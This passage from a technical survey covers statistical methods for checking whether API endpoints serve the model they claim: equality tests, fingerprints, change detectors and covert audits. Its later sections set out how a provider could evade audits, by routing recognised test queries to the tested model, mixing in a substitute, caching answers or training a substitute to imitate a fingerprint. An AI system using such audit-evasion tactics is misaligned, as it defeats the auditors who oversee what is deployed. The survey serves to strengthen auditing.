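where *p_i* is the reference's probability for reply *i* and *q_i* is the endpoint's. Suppose the reference is evenly split between two digits and the endpoint returns one of them 35 times out of 50. The simple estimate is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08.

An honest endpoint would seldom return exactly 25 of each, so its estimate would be slightly above zero too. Wu and colleagues simulate 20,000 honest sets of replies to find this average error, *b_j*, for each prompt *j*. They subtract it from the estimated divergence *D_j*, which they smooth a little to stabilize it, and average over the prompts:

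*S* = (1/12) Σ_j (*D_j* − *b_j*).

They call *S* the average fidelity loss. It can come out slightly negative by chance.

The second part checks for intermittent faults, such as those caused by a misconfigured server. The endpoint generates 500 tokens, and the reference gives the probability it assigns to each one, given the text so far. For each token, the auditor calculates the surprisal, −ln(probability), and subtracts the average surprisal of tokens sampled from the reference at that point. If the reference gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first produces a difference of −0.22 and the second +1.98. An endpoint running the same model picks the first token nine times as often, so the differences average out to zero. The drift of a run is the absolute value of the average difference over its 500 tokens. Wu and colleagues carried out 20 runs per endpoint and reported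 the whole spread, because one bad run in 20 would not show up in the median. They call the upper end of the spread the extreme fidelity loss.

They applied both parts to seven endpoints for the July 31, 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, including DeepSeek's official service as a control. They also ran Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in which the model works on a computer through typed commands.

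| Endpoint | Average fidelity loss *S* | Median drift | Largest drift | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | −0.0007 | 0.0055 | 0.0350 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra | 0.1185 | 0.0052 | 0.0350 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.1250 | 0.0088 | 0.0596 | 37.1% |
| Ark | 0.1591 | 0.0068 | 0.0290 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.1875 | 0.0061 | 0.0198 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.2950 | 0.0041 | 0.0497 | 58.4% |
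| Aliyun | 0.5704 | 0.0075 | 0.0292 | 50.6% |

The official service passed the one-token test and all six outside hosts failed it, with p-values of 0.00035 after a correction for testing several endpoints. The differences were large. An endpoint would score 0.57 if it chose one of two equally likely digits about 97% of the time.

Wu and colleagues do not conclude that any host swapped the weights. The passed control shows that the test doesn't report a difference when it compares the official service with itself. When every outside host differs from that service, the official service may be doing something unusual, such as adding a system prompt. Sampling settings could also be responsible. One such setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before sampling, which directly changes how a model picks digits. The stored data do not show which top-p value each host used.

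The second part ranked the endpoints differently. StreamLake had the lowest median drift but the second-largest single value, which fits a service that usually works well but occasionally does not. DigitalOcean had both the highest median and the highest maximum. Each endpoint had only 20 runs, so a single run can decide the ranking. Wu and colleagues set no pass mark for drift.

Neither part predicted benchmark scores well. On GPQA-Diamond, the seven endpoints scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, with overlapping margins of error. Accuracy was slightly higher where the median drift was larger, but the correlation (0.35) could easily be due to chance. The correlation between *S* and the Terminal-Bench results was only 0.08, and Aliyun, with by far the worst *S*, passed nearly as many tasks as the official service. A failed equality test is therefore weak evidence that a published benchmark score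 is wrong, but much better evidence that the service's model or settings differ from the reference.

DigitalOcean might be an exception. It passed 82.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks that needed the fewest requests to the model but only 13.6% of those that needed the most. The average for five other endpoints fell from 76.5% to 28.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional severe deviations do more harm in long tasks, where one bad step can spoil the result. However, 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts, so slow service could explain much of the gap.

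### Honest settings that look like another model

A legitimate change of settings can trigger any of these tests. Gao and colleagues allowed for two levels of precision. Zhu and colleagues found that their test detected changes in temperature or top-p better than competing tests did. They consider this an advantage because a provider that lets customers choose the temperature should apply the one they choose.

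*API-TAIL* tries to tell changed settings from a substitute model. It relies on the idea that a changed setting makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas a substitute that handles some of the requests produces individual answers that stand out. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and calculates how much more surprising the answer is than expected, in standard deviations.
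2. The auditor finds the one temperature at which these scores average out to about zero over the whole batch, and uses it for all the answers.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. An alarm follows if the count is higher than the claimed model itself would normally produce in any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

For 26 ordinary endpoints serving two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. That result depended on a good list of configurations, including the penalties some services apply to make a model less likely to repeat words. When the researchers left these penalties off the list, their test wrongly flagged the official endpoint of Qwen's developer in 27% of audits. Even with the full list, it flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

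The method also had trouble detecting the substitute most like a neighboring checkpoint, the previous Qwen release of the same size. For long answers written by that model on its developer's platform, the method's power never exceeded 7%. The experiments replaced at most a quarter of the answers. Nobody has shown how well the method works when all of them are replaced, as happens when a developer releases a different checkpoint.

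### A reference for a secret model

If the weights are secret, an auditor can sometimes use the developer's official service as the reference. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares the tools that models choose to call, recommends this for checking resellers and other companies that claim to forward requests to a closed model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test this way to three unofficial services. At one of them, answers sold as coming from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions.

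This approach can't be used to check the developer, because it would compare the official service with itself. A trusted reference then exists only if an independent evaluator held the tested model or collected answers from it before release. Outside testers such as METR already get access to some models in advance, so they could record a sample while they are at it. What they would need depends on the test:

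| Test | What to record before release | Access to the tested model still needed later? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | At least 10 complete answers to each of about 25 prompts | No |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 answers to each of 100 prompts | Yes, to score new answers |
| Ventor-QTest, one-token requests | The probabilities of the possible replies to 12 prompts | No |
| Ventor-QTest, long sequences | Nothing that would be enough | Yes, to score every token |

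Gao and colleagues' test is the easiest to adapt because it compares only finished texts and its permutation test requires no new answers from the reference. The evaluator should record more than the minimum, since nobody can add to the sample once the tested model is no longer available. Repeating the test on ten fresh samples, as Gao and colleagues did, would require 2,500 answers.

The one-token part of Ventor-QTest needs only 12 requests if the developer lets the evaluator see log probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities by sending each prompt many times. Estimating a probability near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 2,500 requests per prompt.

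The other two methods have a more basic problem, because they need the tested model's probabilities for the tokens in answers the endpoint writes after release. The evaluator would have to keep a copy of the weights, or a trusted party would have to keep the tested checkpoint running and score texts on request. The rank-based test may be able to avoid this. The argument that honest ranks are uniform works for any score, so the evaluator could keep the 10,000 recorded answers and score both old and new ones with some open model. The false alarm rate would stay correct, but the test might lose much of its power, and Zhu and colleagues tried only scores from the reference model itself.

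For every test, the evaluator has to record the exact prompts, any system prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the length limit. The evaluator should also run some of the published benchmarks on the same pre-release endpoint. Otherwise nothing connects the early checkpoint that was sampled with the scores the developer later publishes.

If the developer runs the pre-release endpoint, it sees all the evaluator's prompts and could recognize them when they are sent again after launch. An evaluator can avoid this by running the weights on separate hardware. The developer may also have good reasons to change the system prompt or the default reasoning effort at launch, which would make the recorded answers an unfair comparison. If the model is open, the auditor can sample the reference again in the new settings. If it is secret, the evaluator has to guess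 the likely changes in advance and record a separate sample for each, for example with and without a system prompt and at every reasoning level the developer plans to sell.

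## Fingerprints and change tracking when the weights are secret

To prepare an equality test for a secret model, an evaluator has to record thousands of long answers before release and anticipate how the settings might change afterward. A fingerprint is a much shorter record of a model's characteristic answers, such as how often it says "blue" when asked to name a color. Using one takes two steps:

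1. Enrolment. While the tested checkpoint is available, the evaluator sends it a set of questions and records how often it gives each answer.
2. Verification. After release, an auditor sends the same questions to the public endpoint and measures how far its answers are from the record.

After enrolment, the auditor doesn't need the weights or the tested checkpoint, but has to trust that the pre-release endpoint ran the checkpoint that produced the published results. Most of the researchers below wanted to check resellers and hosting companies, so they fingerprinted models that were already public. None of them enrolled a secret checkpoint before its release.

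### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these biases as a fingerprint.

The method has ten tasks, including naming a random number, a favorite color, a random city and the result of a coin flip. Each comes in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 questions. Bruckner sent every question to 165 models through OpenRouter, usually 30 times each, at temperature 1. He used a system prompt to require one-word answers and turned reasoning off so that the word came directly from the model's token probabilities. Collecting the answers cost $34.44, about 21 cents per model.

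To compare an endpoint with the record, the auditor calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each question. If answer *i* has frequency *p_i* in the record and *q_i* at the endpoint, and *m_i* is the average of the two, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ_i *p_i* log₂(*p_i*/*m_i*) + ½ Σ_i *q_i* log₂(*q_i*/*m_i*).

It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sources have no answers in common. Each of the two sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in Ventor-QTest, but taken from the average *m*. A divergence taken directly from the record would be infinite if the endpoint gave an answer missing from the record, which happens often with only 30 samples.

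Here is an example with three questions and invented frequencies:

| Question | Recorded at enrolment | Public endpoint | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 47 (80%), 42 (20%) | 47 (40%), 42 (60%) | 0.125 |
| Favorite color | blue (100%) | blue (50%), teal (50%) | 0.311 |
| Random animal | otter (100%) | fox (100%) | 1 |

For the first question, the average frequencies are 60% for 47 and 40% for 42. The first sum is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.132, the second is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.117, and half their total is 0.125. The average over the three questions is 0.48. If the auditor had set a threshold of 0.25, the endpoint would have failed. If it had also answered "otter" every time, the average would have been 0.145 and it would have passed.

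To see how well any threshold could separate true claims from false ones, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves. Two halves from the same model stood for a true claim, and halves from different models stood for a false one. The median distance was 0.140 for true claims and 0.463 for false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of true claims rejected equals the percentage of false claims accepted. With all 40 questions it was 7.3%, so the method would reject about 12 of the 165 true claims and accept nearly 2,000 of the 27,060 false ones. The rate was 23.3% with one question, 10.6% with eight, and 9.5% with 16 questions asked 15 times each, an audit that costs a few cents at most.

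An auditor of a released model should expect more errors than this. The two halves of each model's answers came from the same period and the same mix of servers, but a developer may well change its servers between testing and release. When Bruckner compared the same model at two different hosts, the median distance rose to 0.227. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

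Bruckner also had to exclude models whose reasoning cannot be turned off and some flagship endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one visible word. These are among the models an auditor would most want to check.

### Forty Questions

In *Forty Questions*, published in October 2026, Parikh asked 94 models 96 everyday questions, such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", and recorded eight answers to almost all of them. Each question requested a one-word answer. Parikh left each model's reasoning at its default setting, so the method also covers models that think before answering.

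To identify an endpoint, Parikh looks for the model most likely to have produced its answers. Each model's score is

Σ log[(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)],

summed over the endpoint's answers. Here *n* is how often the model gave that answer at enrolment, *N* is the number of answers recorded for the question, and *V* is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single new answer from ruling out a model completely. Suppose *N* is 8 and *V* is 20. If one model always said "petrichor" when asked for a smell and another never did, the fractions are 8.1/10 and 0.1/10. One "petrichor" from the endpoint then makes the first model 81 times as likely relative to the second.

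With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. Accuracy was 54.5% with ten answers and 98.4% with 96. Jensen–Shannon divergence was right only about 65% of the time with 40 single answers, because one answer per question gives little information about how often a model gives each answer. Adding the system prompt "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points in a test with 14 models.

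Parikh then checked 96 endpoints at which hosts or developers served 13 open models through OpenRouter. The whole audit cost $7.20. For 92 endpoints, the claimed model was the best match. These were the other four:

- An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94. The endpoint called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and its bills showed exactly as many input tokens as Gemma 4 would use for the same messages. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Within a week the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter.
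- An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2. When Parikh turned off reasoning at other hosts, their K2.5 endpoints matched K2 as well. This one was probably serving K2.5 without reasoning, although the answers would look the same if it had been serving K2.
- An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash narrowly matched Qwen 3.8 27B, then matched Grok 4.5 on a later day. Parikh could not determine which model it ran.
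- Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 matched a later release, Mistral Small 2603, in two of three runs. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the older name. It may also have been serving the right one with a fixed text of about 12 tokens in front of every message.

The Maverick case is convincing because three kinds of evidence agree. The Mistral case is more like that of a secret model, since the developer ran the service and the alternative was another of its own models. Token counts could not distinguish the two Mistral models because both divide text into tokens in the same way, and the case remains unresolved.

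The 92 matches also show only that the claimed model was the nearest of 94 candidates, not that the endpoint ran exactly the right weights. When Parikh compared endpoints for the same model, 18 of the 92 differed significantly from the others serving that model. The method matches a checkpoint that nobody has enrolled to its nearest relative. If a developer retrained Kimi K2.5 slightly and kept the name, the method would probably still report Kimi K2.5.

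### System prompts and other settings

Whether a new system prompt should affect the result depends on the claim the auditor is checking. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) is a fingerprinting method for security testers who want to know which model an application uses, whatever its developers have built around it. It uses eight questions, chosen because their answers differ between models but change little with the system prompt or temperature. Some are about the model's training, since even a model's made-up answers are characteristic of it. The method identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

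*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) treats the same model with a different system prompt, temperature or quantization as a different instance. It is meant for a regulator who has evaluated a model in one configuration and wants to recognize that configuration elsewhere without repeating the evaluation. It prompts the model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and measures how the output departs from true randomness, using tests that include some designed by the US standards agency NIST for cryptographic random number generators. With 32 requests, FLIPS identified the correct instance 77% of the time from among 237 instances based on 25 open models. LLMmap, retrained for the same task, reached at most 33%.

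Most text-based tests are sensitive to settings even when the auditor only wants to check the weights. *AgentProv*, published in August 2026, measures how often this leads to false accusations. The researchers kept the weights of five small open models fixed and changed only the system message, using a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. In these 15 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' equality test wrongly rejected the model ten times, and Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test did so eight times. The single space alone made the equality test reject three of the five models. Such prompts are common. When the researchers checked 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open models, 44% reported token counts that did not fit the model's official format.

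Their own fingerprint uses a model's choice of tools in 20 situations. In one, the user asks the model to schedule a meeting, and the model can choose among four calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions. The auditor repeats each situation 50 times with the tools in random order and records how often the model picks each one. The distance between two models is based on the squared differences between these frequencies, and a permutation test checks whether that distance is larger than chance would explain.

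This method distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open checkpoints. It gave one false alarm in the 15 comparisons with a changed system message, but a prompt that told the model to follow an agent framework's rules caused false alarms for two of six models. An audit takes 1,000 requests and usually costs less than a dollar.

*AgentProv* also shows that the method works without access to weights. Using OpenAI's official service, the researchers could tell apart all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. An evaluator could therefore fingerprint a model with secret weights by recording 1,000 of its tool choices before release. The method is weaker when a provider mixes models, and it failed to detect one that answered half of all requests with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.

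A test that misses harmless changes will also miss some harmful ones. The tool-choice test accepted both of the 8-bit copies in the experiments and one of the two 4-bit copies, and it might well miss a new system prompt that weakened a model's refusals. It is therefore more useful for checking whether a developer ran its safety tests on the released weights than for checking whether a service has stayed the same. FLIPS is more useful for the second check than the first.

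Billing records can help an auditor tell a new prompt from a new model. Parikh found that a one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. The surplus was the same for every message, which suggests that either xAI or OpenRouter adds a long fixed text before each one. An auditor could record the surplus at enrolment and check later whether it has changed. However, an unchanged count does not prove that the prompt is the same, since GPT-5 and four other models could state the current date although their billed token counts were too low to include it.

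### Comparing the endpoint with its own past

If nobody recorded a fingerprint of the tested checkpoint, an auditor can still record the public endpoint's behavior on launch day and compare its later behavior against that record. This can reveal that the service has changed since launch, but not whether the developer launched the model it had tested.

The cheapest version uses log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, together with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests. If *a_i* is the average for token *i* in the earlier period and *b_i* is its average in the later one, the measure of change over *n* tokens is

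*S* = (1/*n*) Σ_i |*a_i* − *b_i*|.

For example, if two tokens' averages move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.56 and −1.10, *S* is (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. A permutation test then shows whether a change of this size is more than the usual variation.

One letter is enough because training usually changes all of a model's weights a little, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts, and a single reply includes up to 20 of those probabilities.

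Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 58 altered copies of each of five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They measured how often comparing the original with an altered copy gave a higher *S* than comparing the original with itself, so a useless test would score 50%. The method averaged 91.5%, against 67% for Gao and colleagues' equality test. The smallest change the method reliably detected was one step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation.

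Changes made with LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, were much harder to detect. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

Checking an endpoint this way every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the equality test. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded supplied log probabilities. Those that did included all of xAI's available models and several of OpenAI's, so the method can work for some models whose weights are secret.

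The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open models. They found one on xAI's Grok 4 and none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. They used a strict threshold for reporting a change, so they probably missed smaller ones. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The log probabilities cannot show whether a provider changed the weights or only the hardware.

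### Border inputs

For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. They call these border inputs. If the two top tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and all others are far behind, the probability of the first is

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)).

When the two tokens tie, each has a probability of 50% at any temperature. If a small update then raises *z*₁ by 0.05, *p*₁ rises to only 51.2% at a temperature of 1, which an auditor could hardly detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and the second token almost never appears. The answers to most other prompts don't change at low temperatures, because the top token stays the same.

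The method, B3IT, works as follows:

1. The auditor sends many very short prompts at the lowest temperature, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer.
2. The auditor sends five of these border inputs 50 times each and records the frequencies.
3. At every later check, the auditor sends each of them three more times.
4. The auditor calculates half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies for each prompt, and averages the results. A high average indicates a change.

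Exact ties can occur because computers round the scores, and small numerical variations decide between tokens that are nearly tied. Three answers per prompt are few, so the check needs several prompts. If nothing has changed, a border input with two equally likely answers will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts will do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

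On altered copies of nine open models with up to 9 billion weights, B3IT scored about 90% on the same scale as log probability tracking, and 87% for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Gao and colleagues' test, which the B3IT researchers adapted to temperature 0, cost $67 a year to reach 88%.

The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so this figure is weak evidence about expensive flagship models. Hidden reasoning is also a problem. Amazon's endpoints for gpt-oss concealed it, so the auditor could not see the first token the model produced.

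Over 23 days of daily checks, eight of 53 endpoints changed and did not change back. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, a different, larger model. A customer could have detected that switch without the changelog for less than a dollar a year.

An auditor who tests an endpoint every hour at a 5% false alarm rate will get about one false alarm a day. Stability Monitor, the system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by accumulating evidence over successive checks and raising an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. It sends 800 short requests per check and needs only the text of the replies.

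In experiments, Stability Monitor detected an 8-bit copy, a new model version and a change of serving software at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it correctly flagged a change unrelated to the weights at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

### Telling neighboring checkpoints apart

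Fingerprints can usually distinguish unrelated models, but an auditor of a model with secret weights more often needs to tell the tested checkpoint from one the developer trained a little further. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that a claim may be about a model's family or its exact version, and that evidence for one does not prove the other.

Successive public releases are mostly distinguishable. Parikh's 94 models include seven versions of Claude Opus and many other close relatives. With 96 answers, the method was right 98.4% of the time, and all its errors confused models within one family. Pasquini and colleagues could separate two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium that differ in how much text they can process. *AgentProv*'s tool-choice test distinguished three versions of Qwen3 4B from one another, and fine-tuned Hermes models from the Llama models they were based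 on. The version of Qwen3 4B trained for reasoning was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as they were from each other.

The results for the one-word method are less clear because Bruckner did not report a separate error rate for sibling versions. About nine in ten of the study's false claims paired models from different families, so an auditor who has to separate siblings should expect an error rate above 7.3%.

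Distance is also an unreliable guide to ancestry. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was only 0.141 from the open model Qwen3 235B, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh found the same resemblance with different questions. This suggests that Writer built Palmyra X5 on Qwen, but does not prove it. If so, Writer's further training barely changed the fingerprint. But Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, which is based on Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, so further training can erase the resemblance.

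Safety training raises the same problem. Some users edit an open model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. When Richardeau and colleagues tested LLMmap on such copies, it generally identified them as the originals, as it is designed to do. A developer could therefore weaken a model's refusals without LLMmap detecting the change. LLMmap also does not reliably identify a modified model's parent. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the correct parent first for only 5 of 22 derived models.

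FLIPS recognized 75% of the edited copies, but only because the researchers had added those copies to its database too. An auditor who suspects a substitution normally has a record of the tested checkpoint but not of the substitute. In an experiment closer to that situation, Richardeau and colleagues left about 10% of the instances out of the database. FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from the missing instances as unknown, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 91% of cases, the missing instance's nearest match differed from it in only one way, such as the system prompt or the quantization.

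The change detectors caught a single step of fine-tuning in experiments that compared small models on the same hardware and software. An evaluator might therefore use them to record a baseline from the tested checkpoint before release, but the developer may change both hardware and software at launch. Border inputs were strongly correlated between hosts of the same model but not identical. A prompt that was a border input at one host had about 2.4 times the odds of being one at another host, compared with a prompt that was not. An alarm after launch could therefore mean that the developer had trained the model further, or only that it had moved the same weights to other machines.

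None of these studies compared a near-final checkpoint of a large model with secret weights to its released version (for example, the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol). It is therefore unknown whether any of these fingerprints could have detected the late changes that developers describe as small. A match can rule out most unrelated models, but it cannot yet rule out a nearby checkpoint of the same model.

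Researchers could begin to test this with open models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. They would record a fingerprint of one checkpoint, then serve both that checkpoint and its successor on different hardware with a new system prompt. The fingerprint would be useful for this purpose only if it still matched the original checkpoint and did not match its successor.

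## Covert audits that look like ordinary use

The tests described so far work only if the provider gives the auditor the same model as everyone else. A provider could use selective routing, sending any request it recognizes as a test to the tested checkpoint and all others to a substitute. In a covert audit, the auditor tries to prevent this by making test requests look like ordinary use. Cheating is especially easy for a developer that runs its own service, since it already has the tested checkpoint and may have seen the auditor's questions during pre-release testing.

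### How a provider could cheat

Wu and colleagues describe five kinds of provider behavior, ranging from honest differences in software to selective routing, which they write as

*Q*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*|*x*) if *h*(*x*) = 1, and *R*(*y*|*x*) if *h*(*x*) = 0.

Here *Q* is the endpoint's distribution of answers, *P* is the claimed model's and *R* is the substitute's. The provider's classifier, *h*, returns 1 for any prompt *x* that it flags as a test.

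A provider can always defeat an audit that uses a fixed, public set of questions by setting *h*(*x*) = 1 for those questions and 0 for everything else. Every answer the auditor receives then comes from the claimed model, so the answers have exactly the same distribution as an honest provider's. No statistic calculated from them can reveal the substitute, however large the sample. Keeping the questions secret only delays this, as Wu and colleagues point out, because someone may leak them or the provider may work them out from repeated audits.

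The classifier may not need to read the prompt. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), whose *KBF* method audits resellers, assume that routing can also depend on the customer's account, the time of the request or how busy the service is. Zhu and colleagues add the customer's earlier requests to this list.

Selective routing uses the same kind of mechanism as a legitimate safety filter, such as Claude Fable 5's disclosed fallback. An auditor who finds that some prompts go to a different model still has to determine what triggers the switch.

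A provider has other ways to cheat. It can send a random share of requests to the substitute, without having to recognize audit queries. It can store the claimed model's answers to known questions and return them without running the model. It can withhold information, such as log probabilities or its settings, which leaves the auditor with weaker tests and more innocent explanations to rule out. It can also train a substitute to imitate a known fingerprint.

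A provider can benefit from recognizing an auditor's requests even if it misses some. Suppose its router sends ordinary requests to the substitute, but recognizes 90% of the auditor's requests and sends those to the tested model. The auditor then sees the substitute's answers to only 10% of the questions, much as if the provider were mixing in a 10% share at random. The router will also mistake some ordinary requests for tests, and each of these mistakes reduces whatever the provider gains from the substitute. An audit that more closely resembles ordinary use therefore forces the provider to answer more ordinary requests with the tested model to avoid detection.

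### The arithmetic of mixing

If a provider replaces a share *s* of requests at random, the distribution of answers becomes

*Q* = (1 − *s*)*P* + *sR*, so that *Q* − *P* = *s*(*R* − *P*).

Every difference between the endpoint and the tested model is therefore *s* times as large as it would be under full replacement. The number of requests needed to detect a difference scales with the inverse square of its size, so roughly as 1/*s*². The table applies this to the earlier coin-flip example, in which the tested model answers "heads" half the time and the substitute 70% of the time. The last column shows the number of requests needed for 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate.

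| Share of requests replaced | Overall share of "heads" | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 47 |
| 50% | 60% | 190 |
| 30% | 56% | 540 |
| 10% | 52% | 4,900 |
| 5% | 51% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 50.2% | 490,000 |

Detecting a substitute model that answers 10% of requests takes about 100 times as many requests as detecting a full replacement. The same rule applies to the equality test by Gao and colleagues. Its measure, MMD², is a squared difference, so when the substitute answers 10% of requests, MMD² falls to 1% of its full-replacement value while the chance error stays about the same.

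A small share is even harder to detect if the substitute closely resembles the tested model. Suppose a quantized copy answers "heads" 52% of the time. If the provider sends it one request in ten, the overall rate of "heads" is 50.2%, and the auditor needs 490,000 requests.

How much an undetected substitution matters depends on the claim. If a substitute model answers 10% of requests, the probability of any answer changes by at most 10 percentage points, so a benchmark score can fall by at most 10 points. The substitute could do more harm when the claim is about safety. If the tested model never gives a dangerous answer and the substitute gives one for every 100 harmful requests, a 10% share produces one dangerous answer for every 1,000 harmful requests.

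### Telltale answers

The 1/*s*² rule applies when the tested model could plausibly have given the substitute's answers too. An auditor can do better if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the tested model almost never gives. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls such an answer a tell. If the substitute produces a tell with probability *q*, the chance of seeing at least one in *m* requests is

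1 − (1 − *sq*)^*m*.

With *q* = 0.5 and a 10% share, 59 requests give a 95% chance of at least one tell. With a 5% share, the auditor needs 119 requests for the same chance. Halving the share roughly doubles the number of requests instead of quadrupling it.

This only works if the tested model produces tells very rarely. If a single tell in 59 requests triggers an alarm, keeping the false alarm rate to 5% requires that the tested model produce a tell in at most about one in every 1,150 answers. To be 95% confident of that, the auditor needs about 3,450 reference answers with no tells. If the model is secret, an evaluator has to collect these answers before release.

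*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a method that checks a model's identity from short random strings it generates, such as eight random digits. The researchers trained a classifier on answers from the claimed model and from possible substitutes, and used it to score how unusual each new string would be for the claimed model. To imitate a dishonest provider, they mixed real answers from 17 commercial models. For a typical pair of clearly different models, a batch with 5% of its answers replaced looked more suspicious than an honest batch 95% of the time with about 64 requests. Reaching the same rate took about 32 requests when 10% of answers were replaced, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%.

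Those figures come from ranking batches without a fixed alarm threshold. The full audit sets its threshold in advance and needs more requests. With 80 requests and a 30% share, its average power was 85% and its false alarm rate was 1.7%. Leaving the substitute out of the classifier's training data lowered the power only to 78%, which is encouraging because an auditor seldom knows what the substitute is.

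IRIS can also estimate the share. If a fraction *f* of the answers are tells, and the claimed model and the substitute produce tells at rates *a* and *q*, the estimate is

*s* ≈ (*f* − *a*)/(*q* − *a*).

Suppose these rates are 1% and 60%, and 16 of 80 answers are tells, so *f* is 20%. The estimated share is 0.19/0.59, or about 32%. If the substitute is unknown, the auditor can set *q* to 1, which gives a lower estimate of 0.19/0.99, or about 19%.

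The results for the full audit cover 218 of 272 pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the two models' strings were too hard to tell apart. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as those within the Qwen3 family. A developer that mixes in a neighboring checkpoint would probably create another such pair, and the 1/*s*² rule would then apply again.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

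Few customers ask for random digits 80 times, so a provider could easily recognize an IRIS audit. KBF uses more ordinary-looking questions about obscure numerical facts, near the limit of what the claimed model can recall. Most models give the same answer about common facts, and the claimed model's own answer keeps changing for very obscure ones. KBF therefore uses questions between these extremes, to which the model repeats one answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models often don't share. In an experiment with four models, each repeated its recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other three matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

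The audit has three steps:

1. The claimed model proposes questions and answers, and the auditor keeps those it answers consistently under several prompts and settings.
2. The auditor asks the claimed model the remaining questions again and counts how often it departs from its recorded answers. From this count, the auditor calculates an upper limit for the model's true mismatch rate, with 99% confidence.
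3. The auditor puts the questions to the endpoint and raises an alarm if there are significantly more mismatches than this limit allows.

For GPT-5.4, Fang and colleagues kept 317 questions, and the model's answers differed from its own recorded answers on 1.6% of them. The upper limit on the mismatch rate is then about 4%, and an endpoint that answers all 317 questions fails if it has about 20 mismatches.

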